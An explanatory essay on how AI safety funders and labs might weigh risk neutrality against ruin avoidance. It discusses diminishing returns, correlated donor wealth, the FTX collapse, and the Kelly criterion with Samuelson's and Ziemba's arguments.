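# Risk neutrality versus ruin avoidance in choosing AI safety strategies

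## What choice do AI safety funders and labs face?

A philanthropic funder with $100 million to spend on reducing the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI could give it all to one programme of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Or it could divide the money among alignment research, a campaign for an international halt to developing the most powerful systems, and defences against people who would use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The companies that build frontier AI, usually called labs, make a similar choice when they assign researchers and computing power to safety work, though they also have a business to protect.

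Funders and labs can draw on two traditions when making such choices. Within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, some people have argued that donors should back whatever does the most good on average, even when the money will most likely achieve nothing. Gamblers and investors have a different tradition of never taking a bet that could wipe them out. Its best-known rule is the Kelly criterion, a 1956 formula for how much of one's wealth to bet. A newer school called ergodicity economics arrives at similar advice through different reasoning. The two traditions do disagree, but much of their apparent conflict comes from using "risk" and "ruin" to mean several different things.

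The sum in the example is realistic. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that two foundations each expect to give up to about $100 million to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, is on track to commit over $1 billion, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

### Theories of victory

Each way of spending the money relies on an account of how things could turn out well. People who work on AI governance call this a theory of victory, a term from military strategy. It describes a state in which the risk of catastrophe from AI is low and stays low, and how the world could get there. A theory can fail because the state it aims for still carries a small risk each year, and small risks accumulate. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* calculates that a 1% yearly chance of existential catastrophe (one that kills humanity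 or permanently wrecks its prospects) comes to about 63% over a century. A theory can also fail because nobody could act on it. For example, an unforeseen technical barrier might stop AI progress for good, but a funder can't do anything with that hope.

Alignment research aims for a world in which superhuman AI does what people intend. This requires methods good enough to justify confidence in such a system, and developers who adopt them in time. One programme of this kind already has heavy backing. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, receives $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving is its only funder to start with. How concentrated this bet is depends on whose budget one considers. It is concentrated for Resolution's staff,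 but the grant is less than a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in the year, and Resolution will spend the money on a portfolio of research areas.

The halt instead aims to keep anyone from building superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has worked since 2023 for an international agreement to that end. Under the draft that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes, the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. Signatories would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. About 30 models had already passed ten times that figure by 2025. Signatories would also move every cluster of AI chips with more than roughly $500,000 worth of hardware into monitored facilities. Donors' money would pay for persuasion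 and for technical work on how each side could check that the other was complying. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) think the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

Defences against misuse belong to a third theory of victory, in which protective technology stays ahead of attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named this strategy "defensive acceleration". The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the lab OpenAI, has made part of this work a priority. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by OpenAI co-founder Zaremba, lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures, early detection of outbreaks, and cybersecurity for institutions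 that cannot afford their own. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, which the Foundation now regards as "only one part of the puzzle". Air filters and patched software would do less against a very capable system that its developers could not control, so this theory is incomplete without another way to deal with that danger.

The three overlap in other ways too. MIRI wants a halt partly to buy time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, which is alignment research. Resolution counts evidence of why alignment is hard as a worthwhile result, and such evidence would presumably help anyone arguing for a halt. Other proposals include using a single well-controlled AI system to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one.

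### Money and value

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of $15 has an expected value of $1.50. A guaranteed dollar could still be the better choice, because dollars are only one way to measure outcomes. Decision theorists use the word utility for a number that represents how good or preferable an outcome is, and they calculate expected utility with the same weighted average.

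The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells a 1738 example from Daniel Bernoulli in which the two measures differ. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and has a 50% chance of paying 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of paying nothing. Its average payout is 10,000 ducats, more than its price. Buying it makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, because the ducats the pauper could lose matter more to him than the ducats he could gain. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of money. Philanthropy has a counterpart in diminishing returns, where each further dollar or worker achieves less than the one before because a sensible funder pays for the best projects first.

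Someone can therefore be "risk-neutral" about money or about value. Being risk-neutral about money means ranking gambles by expected money alone, so that a 50% chance of $2 is as good as a sure $1, while being risk-neutral about value means ranking them by the expected amount of good done. Suppose that the funder's first $100 million would do one unit of good per million dollars, and anything beyond that half a unit per million. An investor offers the funder a coin flip that turns the $100 million into $220 million on heads and loses all of it on tails.

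| | Money | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the flip | $100 million | 100 units |
| Heads | $220 million | 160 units |
| Tails | $0 | 0 units |
| Average of the flip | $110 million | 80 units |

The flip yields $110 million on average, compared with $100 million for keeping the money, so a funder who is risk-neutral about money takes it. A funder who is risk-neutral about value declines it, not from fear of losing as such, but because it produces 80 units of value on average instead of 100. At these rates, the prize for heads would have to exceed $300 million for the flip to do more good on average than keeping the money.

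Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, compared a certain $1 billion for charity with a 10% chance of $15 billion. The gamble has the higher expected payout, $1.5 billion. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, would still lean towards the certain billion, because $15 billion would multiply a niche field's funding two to five times, and the last grants would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. If both sums were a thousand times smaller, he would take the gamble, since $15 million spread over several years would add little to the same field's funding. His attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but returns diminish less with the smaller sums. One reader disagreed about the billions, arguing that returns would fall more slowly than Wiblin supposed. The gamble is better if $15 billion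 would do more than ten times as much good as $1 billion, so its average dollar must do more than two-thirds as much good as the average dollar of the $1 billion.

Someone can also be cautious about value itself, preferring a sure 100 units of good to a coin flip between nothing and 220. Diminishing returns cannot explain that preference, because the units already measure the good done. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes a person who avoids a gamble because extra dollars are worth less to her from one who avoids it because she gives more weight to bad outcomes. Standard expected utility theory permits only the first kind of caution, but Buchak argues that the second can be rational too.

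### Four kinds of ruin

Ruin here means a loss from which the actor cannot recover. Advice to avoid ruin is incomplete until we know whose ruin is meant, and in AI safety there are at least four possibilities.

The simplest form of ruin is running out of money. A donor who has lost everything cannot make more grants, just as a gambler who has lost everything cannot keep betting. Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, warns in *Most donors get risk wrong* that many donors hold the money they plan to give away in the stock of a single company, often an AI company. Lewars cites Hendrik Bessembinder's research on about 26,000 American stocks since 1926, in which the most common lifetime outcome was a total loss.

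An organisation can be ruined even when others in its field still have money. A research group closes when it cannot pay its staff, however promising its work, and a lab can go out of business. When a funder goes bankrupt, the organisations that depend on it often do too. Wiblin points out that people build careers and institutions expecting a known level of funding, so a foundation that gambles its endowment and loses may leave them stranded with half-finished projects. The result can be worse than if the foundation had never existed.

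A movement can also lose its reputation. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the most prominent donors in effective altruism. Based on the reports then available, Wiblin judged that the misuse of other people's money had hurt customers and investors, damaged trust in society, and set back the causes that some of FTX's staff had wanted to help. Such losses do not appear on a donor's balance sheet, and a donor who remains solvent cannot simply buy back the trust.

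Finally, ruin for humanity would mean extinction or a permanent loss of control over its future, after which nobody could try again.

A sound argument about one kind of ruin may fail for another. The Kelly formula applies to a bettor who can choose what fraction of a bankroll to stake and bet again with what remains. Humanity cannot stake a tenth of its survival and keep the rest. When a donor goes broke, other donors remain, so the ruin is less final for the cause than for the donor. How much less final it is depends on what the other donors own. Lewars notes that much of the effective-giving world is exposed to the same AI stocks, and a crash would shrink all of those fortunes together.

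Avoiding one kind of ruin can even make another more likely. If dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, a foundation that spends slowly to avoid running out of money will have left most of it unspent when it was needed. A lab that stops a training run for safety reasons may make everyone else safer but endanger its own business, and a rival that continues training to stay solvent may put everyone else at greater risk.

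### Attitude to risk and allocation of money

Most discussions of this subject conflate two questions. One is whether an actor should care only about the average outcome or give extra weight to avoiding bad ones. The other is which allocation of its resources would best serve its aim. An actor's attitude to risk does not by itself settle the allocation, since bold funders need not concentrate their resources and cautious funders need not diversify. *Risk aversion*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, lists giving to only one charity among the surprising conclusions of risk neutrality, but notes countervailing considerations.

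Those considerations can be decisive. Suppose a funder who is risk-neutral about value has $100 million, and each million does 1 unit of good in alignment research, 0.8 in the campaign for a halt and 0.7 in defences against misuse. If those rates hold however much the funder spends, all the money should go to alignment, for 100 units; an equal three-way split would yield about 83. But if the rate in each area halves after the first $40 million, putting everything into alignment yields 70 units, while giving $40 million to alignment, $40 million to the halt and $20 million to defences yields 86. The funder should then diversify, despite still being risk-neutral. Tomasik (2013) made a similar distinction between kinds of charity. For large charities that can absorb a lot of money, Tomasik advised donors to be roughly risk-neutral and not to diversify. For small start-ups he advised the reverse,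 because returns diminish quickly and donors learn from funding several projects.

Caution can also favor concentrating the money. If each of the three efforts needs $80 million to have any chance of working, a funder whose priority is to avoid total failure should put the money into one of them, because dividing it equally guarantees that all three fail.

A funder's attitude to risk still matters. Buchak argues that a donor who gives extra weight to bad outcomes can therefore have good reason to divide money between charities, even where a risk-neutral donor would give it all to the most promising one. But to decide how to divide the money, a funder also needs to know how much more each effort would achieve with more money and how likely the efforts are to fail together.

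Lewars advises donors who say they tolerate risk but make only a handful of grants. Borrowing a figure from venture capital, Lewars supposes that about 4% of risky grants become big successes, so a donor who makes five has an 82% chance of no big success. Lewars recommends spreading the risky money over many more grants, usually through a fund. This makes at least one success more likely. But if the grants are equally promising and a dollar does as much good in one as in another, it doesn't change the expected amount of good, so a donor who is risk-neutral about value has no reason yet to prefer more grants. When a reader asked why donors shouldn't give everything to the opportunity with the highest expected value, Lewars called that defensible for a donor willing to take the risk. Even that donor would need to know whether the last few million would do more good at the second-best opportunity.

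## Why would an altruist ignore financial risk?

Extra money matters less and less to someone who spends it on herself, but it can keep doing as much good when spent on other people. If a donation vaccinates ten children, one twice as large vaccinates about twenty, and the twentieth child gains as much from the vaccine as the first. On this view, a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000 is as good as a sure gift of $1,000, and a donor should take the gamble if the odds are any better.

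### The linear-returns argument

Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to careers in 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012), using the example of Sam, a Google software engineer who is tempted to start a company. The economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward had followed thousands of American startups that raised venture capital, and found that the average founding team's shares brought in $9.2 million. About two-thirds of the teams ended up with less than $1 million, while the top 2% of companies produced about half of the founders' total gains. Hall and Woodward also calculated that, under standard assumptions about risk aversion, a random team's stake would be worth no more than a guaranteed $900,000 to someone who planned to spend the money on personal consumption.

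A would-be founder who only wants a nicer life might therefore do about as well by staying at Google, but one who plans to give the money away can value the stake at closer to the full $9.2 million. Shulman suggested that Sam stop donating $10,000 from his salary and instead plan to give away, say, half of anything he made above $10 million. Sam could then be about as well off as before, and his expected donations would be far larger. The argument holds only if his donations are not large enough to use up the cause's best opportunities.

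Most donors meet that condition easily. According to *Counterfactual Giving*, a philosophy paper, Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, so a typical lawyer who donated a year's salary would change the total by less than one part in three million. The paper's author would not trade a decent retirement for a 70% chance of one twice as good and a 30% chance of none, but would take the same gamble with a lifetime of donations.

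A donor with an uncertain income can use this difference. In the paper's example, an engineer earns $100,000 and has a 25% chance of earning another $100,000, which she gets only if her employer goes public. If she gave away 10% of her income either way, her donation would average $12,500. She could instead give $50,000 if the company goes public and nothing if it doesn't. The average donation is the same, but her own spending is steadier because the charity bears more of the risk.

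The same logic is behind Tomasik's advice to pick one large charity instead of diversifying. Tomasik thinks people who spread their donations to be sure of having some impact neglect how much impact they have. Sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if it doesn't feel ten times as good to the donor.

### The parasite example

A thought experiment that appeared after the collapse of FTX takes the argument to an extreme. A fatal parasite has infected all 1,024 residents of a town. A pharmacist will cure one resident, picked at random, for each gold coin a donor pays. The donor has one coin. The pharmacist also offers her a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of losing it all. She can repeat the bet as often as she likes.

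Ten wins in a row would turn one coin into 1,024 and cure everyone. The chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or 1 in 840. If the donor buys one cure and stops, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting it. Playing on raises the expected number of cures from 1 to 1.22, even though the whole town dies in 839 cases out of 840. It also improves every resident's chance of survival, so a resident who cared only about surviving would want her to play.

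One reader objected that the donor could do better if she could choose her stake. Betting one coin at a time at the same odds, she would have about a 4% chance of reaching 1,024 coins before going broke, more than thirty times the 1 in 840 chance she gets by staking everything. But getting there would take roughly 50,000 flips, and she may not have that long because of the parasite. If she has time for only ten flips, staking everything each time gives the highest expected number of cures. So the example supports all-or-nothing bets for someone who can't make smaller ones or can't wait.

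It also depends on the last cure doing as much good as the first. The example's author thinks only a few causes come close to this. He would accept a double-or-nothing bet on the annual budget of GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, at a 60% chance of winning but not at 51%. He thinks returns diminish steeply in AI safety, so that the second $100 million of research buys much less than the first. He would still let ordinary donors stake everything they plan to give on a 51% bet, as long as losing would not seriously harm others.

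### How much a donor's size matters

A formula shows why the advice differs for large and small donors. Suppose the good done in a field is proportional to M^(1−η), where M is the money spent there and η measures how quickly returns diminish. Doubling the money then doubles the good if η = 0, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if η = 0.5.

Suppose a funder supplies all of a field's money and can bet the entire budget, double or nothing. Winning multiplies the good done by 2^(1−η) and losing reduces it to zero, so the bet increases the expected good only if the chance of winning is more than 1/2^(1−η).

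| η | Good done with twice the budget | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 times | 50% |
| 0.375 | 1.54 times | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 71% |
| 0.75 | 1.19 times | 84% |

In 2021, staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimated the 0.375 figure for global health by fitting a curve of this kind to GiveWell's projections, though they were unsure of those projections. If their estimate is right, a sole funder should refuse to bet the whole budget even with a 60% chance of winning.

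A small donor can accept much worse odds. If η is 0.5, a donor who supplies 1% of the field's money needs only about a 50.1% chance of winning, assuming everyone else contributes the same amount whether the donor wins or loses. A foundation that supplies 10% would need 51.3%, so it should turn down the pharmacist's odds. In AI safety, where Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion this year, someone with $10,000 to give can more or less ignore diminishing returns, but a foundation with $100 million cannot.

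Wiblin's comparison of a certain $1 billion with a 10% chance of $15 billion was a correction on this point. The description of his podcast interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, published in April 2022, had called it "totally rational" for a donor to pursue the higher expected payout. After FTX failed, Wiblin wrote that returns to extra money are certainly not linear at large scales, and that they diminish sooner in niche fields than in something like global poverty. He explained that almost none of his listeners would ever handle billions, and that he had wanted to show them the case for being less cautious. But he wished he had told them that this case applies only if their risks are not correlated with those of everyone else in their field.

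How fast returns diminish at the top depends partly on how fast a funder can find good projects. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. A donor who is risk-neutral about money would give up a sure $1 million for a 1 in 900 chance of $1 billion, but on Tomasik's guess the chance would have to be at least 1 in 500 for the gamble to do as much expected good. Tomasik had taken years to find a few charities with budgets of around $1 million that seemed exceptional, and a billionaire would need hundreds of them. Foundation staff could search for them, but their choices would drift away from the donor's values, and applicants would learn to make their projects look like what the foundation wanted.

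The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more optimistic. In *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013), he argued that a second million looks much less useful than the first mainly because the donor has not yet thought about how to spend it, and that with time the donor can find a better use for it. Donors to AI safety may not have that time if dangerous systems are only a few years away.

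### When donors' fortunes move together

The 50.1% figure depends on the assumption that other donors' money stays the same whether the small donor wins or loses. Christiano opens his essay with the small-donor argument, which he calls his "knee-jerk response", but then rejects it because he thought investors could rarely make this assumption. People who become 50% richer tend to give about 50% more, so when the stock market rises 10%, roughly 10% more money becomes available to every cause, however many donors it has. A small donor who owns shares will usually lose money when other donors do, which is also when good projects are short of funds.

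Tomasik accepted the point and gave an example. Suppose a charity prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million, and 0.9 units per dollar after that. With a budget of $110 million, an extra dollar prevents 0.9 units. If a crash cuts the budget to $90 million, an extra dollar prevents a full unit. A donor too small to affect the rate should therefore still care about having money left after a crash. Something like this happened in 2008 and 2009, when donations to Yale fell by 28% as the market fell by 38%.

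The economist Philip Trammell has made the most thorough case that philanthropists should invest more cautiously than effective altruists usually recommend. He imagines a billionaire who wants 60% of his fortune in shares and 40% in bonds, and who divides it among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them hold that mix, the last manager should hold it too. She shouldn't put everything into shares just because her million is a tiny part of the total. Similarly, a small donor should ask what mix would suit all of a cause's donors together, and invest to bring the total closer to it.

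Like the bolder writers, Trammell assumes that a philanthropist should maximise the expected amount of good. They disagree about how quickly returns diminish and what other donors own. Christiano still favoured risky investments. Shares had historically earned about three percentage points a year more than safe bonds, which he thought was ample reward for the risk. He also suspected that most altruists invested too timidly, so a small donor could correct for this by holding only risky assets. Tomasik thought the effect of market crashes was real but small, because the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly for a charity than for an individual as wealth grows.

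Trammell doubts that good evidence supports that last claim. As far as he can tell, university endowments and large foundations hold portfolios about as risky as 70% shares and 30% bonds, and he thinks they may have good reason to. He accepts one argument for taking more risk than an ordinary household would. A donor willing to support any cause can move to the next-best one when the best is fully funded, so returns diminish more slowly. One critic replied that this matters a great deal, and that the needs of the world's poor depend much less on share prices than a typical investor's own spending does. The reply applies better to malaria than to AI safety, because so much AI safety funding comes from technology fortunes.

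Startups are the main exception to the rule about correlated losses, because a company can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the market. An ordinary founder dislikes having so much wealth tied up in one firm, but can't sell most of their stake without making buyers suspicious. Christiano and Trammell agree that a small altruistic donor should mind this risk less, which gives some support to Shulman's advice to Sam. Trammell adds that startups tend to do worse than other companies when the market falls. If many altruists start companies, the rest should hold safer assets to compensate.

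The effective altruism movement lost money in 2022 when FTX failed, cryptocurrencies crashed, and shares in the technology companies Meta and Asana, which had funded much of the movement's giving, lost most of their value. Trammell argues that an endowment in safe bonds would have done far more good by the end of that year. A reader pointed out that the US Treasury market as a whole lost about 13% that year, so the endowment would have had to hold cash or very short-term bonds.

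The movement's exposure to a few technology companies has if anything grown. In November 2026 Anthropic, the lab that makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the stock that the company and its employees have committed to charity at about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95 on their first day, and about $144 billion two trading days later. These figures exclude the seven cofounders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, which is not legally binding. Most of these donors cannot diversify yet, because they may have to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year. Not all of this money will go to AI safety, but any group that hopes for some of it now depends on one company's stock price. The engineer who gives $50,000 or nothing is a small donor, but a thousand colleagues with the same plan would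 together give either $50 million or nothing.

An AI safety donor has one respectable reason to hold AI shares anyway. Christiano notes that a dollar can be worth more in some futures than in others, and that money for preventing catastrophes is worth most in troubled times. AI shares may do best when AI is advancing fastest, which could be when safety work is most urgent. But they would also make other AI safety donors richer then, so it is hard to tell whether an extra dollar would be worth more or less.

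### Concentrated donors in a diversified field

A similar argument applies to choosing projects rather than investments, and it suggests that a field can be diversified even when nobody in it diversifies. Suppose 1,000 donors each put all their money into a different project with a 10% chance of success. Each donor will probably achieve nothing, but if the projects are independent, about 100 of them should succeed. Someone who wanted to avoid total failure in the field would have no reason to ask any of these donors to choose a safer project.

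The result is very different if the projects succeed or fail for the same reasons. In the second row of the table below, all the projects depend on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 20% chance of success; if it is false, they all fail.

| Relation between the 1,000 projects | Expected successes | Likely result | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
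| Independent | 100 | 80 to 120 | Practically zero |
| One shared assumption | 100 | None, or about 200 | 50% |
| All succeed or fail together | 100 | None, or 1,000 | 90% |

The expected number of successes is the same in every row, so a donor who is risk-neutral about value should prefer independence only if the first few successes matter most. Tomasik describes two altruists who would each have a 3% chance of earning $10 million by joining a startup. Their expected earnings total $600,000 whether they join the same startup or different ones. But joining separate, unrelated startups raises the chance that at least one of them gets rich from 3% to almost 6%, and the first $10 million may help their cause much more than the second.

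Donors also have to choose different projects, and advice to back the single best option does not ensure that they do. A thousand donors with the same evidence and values would all pick the same one. If they give one after another and can see earlier donations, later donors can switch once the best project has enough money. But if they all give at once, or follow the same recommendation without checking how much has already come in, they can overfund one project and leave the second-best with nothing.

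Independence is harder to arrange, because many effective altruist projects got started because a few funders liked them, and many grew out of the same ideas. Their founders may share mistakes as well as insights. One skeptic thinks that people in the movement often greatly overrate long shots, and that the smaller the claimed chance of success, the more likely the estimate is too high. If 1,000 donors make unrelated errors, the errors will partly cancel out. But if they all mistake a 1% chance for a 10% chance, the field should expect 10 successes instead of 100, however many different projects they support.

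## What does the Kelly criterion prove?

In the parasite example, a donor with time for only ten flips gets the highest expected number of cures by staking everything on each one. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) concluded that a gambler who can go on betting forever should stake much less. Kelly wanted to put a value on a noisy communication line, so he imagined a gambler whose private wire brings him baseball results while other people are still taking bets at even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet all he has and double his money with every game. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives him the highest expected wealth, but he eventually loses it all.

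### Deriving the formula

Suppose the wire is right with probability p, and the gambler stakes the same fraction f of his money on every game. A win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If he starts with V₀ and has W wins and L losses, he ends with

V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

log(V/V₀) = W log(1 + f) + L log(1 − f)

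By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent results settles near its expected value. Over a long series of games the share of wins therefore approaches p, and the average growth per game approaches

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This growth rate is highest where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% of his money, and one with a 50% chance should stake nothing. Kelly used the logarithm because the logarithms of successive results add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He stressed that this reason has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

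The mathematician Edward Thorp used Kelly's rule to size his bets when he counted cards at blackjack. His paper *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) gives a version of the rule for uneven odds. If a winning bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the best fraction of the bankroll to stake is (bp − q)/b, where p is the chance of winning and q is the chance of losing.

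This formula can give very large or very small stakes. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011), describe an investment with an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of the investor's wealth, though the investor put in only 10%. Long shots get much smaller stakes because, as *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, the fraction of wealth staked is always smaller than the chance of winning. In one calculation, lottery players who choose unpopular numbers expect to make 83 cents on each dollar, but their Kelly stake is only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million they own. Investors who follow the Kelly criterion closely therefore often hold a few very large positions rather than spreading their money around.

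### Ten rounds, then a hundred

Over ten rounds of the even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, a gambler who stakes everything each time has an expected wealth of 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, times his starting money. He has a 0.6% chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 times his starting money, and otherwise he ends with nothing, so the expected wealth comes entirely from that one case.

A gambler who stakes 20% of his current wealth on each bet has an expected final wealth of only 1.04¹⁰, or 1.48, times his starting wealth. But his median result, six wins and four losses, leaves him with 1.22 times his starting wealth, and he has about a 63% chance of finishing ahead.

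Over 100 rounds the average and the median differ much more.

| Stake in each round | Long-run growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 times the start | 7.2 times |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 times | 50.5 times |
| 30% | 1.5% | 4.4 times | 339 times |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 times | 2,200 times |
| 50% | −3.3% | 0.03 times | 13,800 times |
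| 100% | Total loss | Nothing | 83 million times |

Average wealth rises as the stake increases, because a few very lucky runs account for more and more of it. Median wealth peaks at the Kelly stake. Its growth falls to zero at just under 39%, and above that the gambler's wealth shrinks towards nothing even though every bet is in his favour. At 40%, for example, six wins and four losses multiply his money by 0.98.

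### Overbetting and half Kelly

Small errors in the stake slow growth by about the same amount in either direction. Stakes of 10% and 30% produce nearly the same growth, although the larger stake brings much wilder swings. Large errors do more harm when they lead to overbetting. A gambler who thinks his 60% chance of winning is only 50% doesn't bet and keeps his money, but if he thinks it is 75%, he stakes half of what he has in each round and will typically have lost 97% of his money after 100 rounds.

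When Thorp tested a sports-betting system in 1994 with a bankroll of $50,000, he used low estimates of his edge because overbetting costs much more than underbetting. The system made $123,000 in 101 days of betting.

Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Thorp calculates that "half Kelly" keeps about three-quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting money from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8. In the 60% game, a full Kelly bettor has about an 18% chance of being behind after 100 rounds, compared with 6% for a half Kelly bettor. Neither stake is better in every way, but *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, an essay by a critic of full Kelly betting, suggests that between a fifth and a half of the Kelly stake suits most people's actual preferences.

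Bettors also have a reason to bet less that doesn't depend on their preferences. They have to estimate their edge, and the bets that look best are often the ones they have overestimated. According to *KellyBench* (2026), the professional gambler Bill Benter staked less than full Kelly partly to protect himself against such errors. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a paper on investment systems, derives the best stake as s²/(s² + τ²) of the full Kelly amount, where s² measures the strength of the bettor's real edge and τ² measures the error in estimating it. When the two are equal, the bettor should use half Kelly, and full Kelly would produce no growth.

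The same paper shows that cutting the stake by this fraction is equivalent to correcting the estimate and betting full Kelly on the corrected estimate. So a funder who has already marked down an optimistic forecast should not also halve the stake for the same reason. Few funders know the size of their errors well enough to calculate τ², but someone who has made only a few large bets in a new field should assume it is large.

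### How long is the long run?

Kelly proved a theorem about two gamblers who face the same endless series of independent bets. One stakes the Kelly fraction every time, and the other stakes a different fixed fraction. With probability one, the Kelly bettor eventually gets ahead and stays ahead.

Kelly pointed out that he had not compared his rule with strategies that change the fraction from bet to bet. The statistician Leo Breiman made that comparison in 1961. He showed that the Kelly bettor's wealth eventually becomes an arbitrarily large multiple of the wealth produced by any essentially different strategy. He also showed that no strategy has a meaningfully shorter expected time to reach a very large wealth target.

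The theorem does not give a time by which the Kelly bettor takes the lead for good. After one round of the 60% game, anyone who staked more than 20% has a 60% chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor. After two rounds, anyone who staked less than 20% has a 64% chance of being ahead, because only two straight wins favour the larger stake. A full Kelly bettor needs about 390 rounds to have an 84% chance of leading a half Kelly bettor.

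The Kelly bettor takes far longer to pull ahead when the edge is smaller. Thorp considers a bet with a 51% chance of winning, where the Kelly stake is 2%. After 10,000 rounds, the Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 1%, and it takes 160,000 rounds for that chance to reach 98%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait can be especially long for business ventures and undiversified speculative shares, the kinds of assets many AI safety donors own. A foundation that makes one very large decision a year will never make enough of them to get much assurance from the theorem.

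### Samuelson's objection

Kelly conceded that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the best stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke or rich. The economist Paul Samuelson argued this point for decades. He accepted in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) that over enough rounds a Kelly bettor would almost certainly end up richer than someone like himself, who bet according to his own taste for risk. But in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011) he argued that this does not make the Kelly stake the best one. A strategy that almost always wins can still have a lower expected utility, because its rare losses can matter more than its frequent wins.

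The same objection applies to philanthropy. Suppose again that the good a sole funder does by spending an amount M is proportional to M^(1−η), where η measures how quickly returns diminish. The funder uses the whole budget as a bankroll for the 60% game and then spends what is left. The stake f that maximizes expected good satisfies (1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/η).

| η | Best stake in the 60% game |
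|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.375 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 26% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 20% |
| 2 | 10% |

The Kelly stake is best only when η is 1, meaning that each doubling of the budget does the same amount of additional good. (The formula M^(1−η) doesn't work at that value, so the logarithm replaces it.) None of these stakes depends on how many rounds remain, so a longer game doesn't bring them closer to 20%.

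In about 82% of cases, a funder who stakes 20% will be richer after 100 rounds than one who stakes 38%. But if η = 0.5, the funder who stakes 38% does more good on average, 7.1 times as much as a funder who never bets, compared with 4.4 times for the funder who stakes 20%. Sam Bankman-Fried used similar reasoning to argue for staking more than the Kelly criterion recommends.

The essay *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* uses a similar argument against the popular idea that Kelly corrects expected value for repeated bets. Someone who cares only about average wealth should stake everything in a single round, and also in each of a hundred rounds. If that seems crazy to someone, they probably don't value money that way. The essay still calls Kelly a decent rule of thumb for individuals, because separate evidence suggests that people value their own money roughly logarithmically. Ergodicity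 economics defends Kelly differently, by averaging over time instead of over possible outcomes.

### Ziemba's reply

The finance professor William Ziemba corresponded with Samuelson about these questions and published a reply after Samuelson's death, *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016). Ziemba agrees that the Kelly criterion maximises expected utility only for a logarithmic utility function, and denies that its supporters claimed otherwise. He also agrees that a long series of favourable bets can end badly, and illustrates this with a simulation.

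The simulated bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets. The chance of winning ranges from 19% to 57%, but the odds always give an average profit of 14 cents per dollar staked. Ziemba and a colleague ran the simulation 1,000 times.

| Result after 700 bets | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | $18 | $145 |
| Median | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Average | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Best | $483,883 | $111,770 |
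| Runs that ended with a profit | 87% | 95% |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 17% | 0.1% |

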